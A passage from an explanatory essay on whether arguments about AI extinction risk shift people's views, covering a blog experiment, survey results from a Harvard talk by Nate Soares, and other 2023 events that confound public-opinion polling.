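A reader complained that one of the four essays, *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, leaned on the opinions of important people. Its effect faded the most over the month. Alexander attributed the drop to noise, and other readers found the essay dull, so the result is weak evidence that the effect of citing authorities fades.

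The second study tested the effect of a live speaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

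The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up only one, from the middle of the 40 to 60 percent range to the middle of the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

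Neither audience resembled the public. Only about 2 percent of Alexander's participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and all of them had chosen to read a blog whose author took the risk seriously. The Harvard audience had come on a weekday evening for a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and their median answer at the start was ten times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Such people may be unusually open to the argument, or they may already be so worried that they can't become much more so. Either way, their shifts of half a point and 6.4 percentage points don't show how the same words would affect someone who wasn't interested.

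Self-selection is less of a problem for Alexander's study, because he compared groups within his audience. He assigned readers to groups by birth date, which is unrelated to their views, so the difference between the AI essays and the control is a fair estimate for his readers. Kestin and Soares had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers to please a speaker they had just applauded, and someone who disliked the talk could have left before the second survey. One of Alexander's readers similarly asked whether his result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the test. Alexander had removed the authors' names from the essays, but everyone knew he was hosting them.

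### Other causes that came at the same time

Several other changes could have made people more worried in 2023, or more willing to take a warning seriously:

- **ChatGPT.** Using such tools may itself have worried people. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. Users were probably also younger and more interested in the subject, so the tools may not be the reason.
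- **GPT-4.** It came out between Monmouth's second poll and YouGov's first. Those polls used different questions and methods, so nobody can read its effect from the difference between them.
- **Statements by companies.** Most headlines attributed the extinction statement to executives, so a reader whom it alarmed may never have noticed Hinton's name.
- **More coverage of AI in general.** Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who found that interest in AI at *The New York Times* had risen markedly since 2009, well before the first wave. They also cite Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release and found more of them afterwards, with a more negative tone.

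The extinction statement came six months after the release of ChatGPT. No pollster asked the same people the same question at each event in that period, so the available figures can't separate the effects of these events on public opinion.
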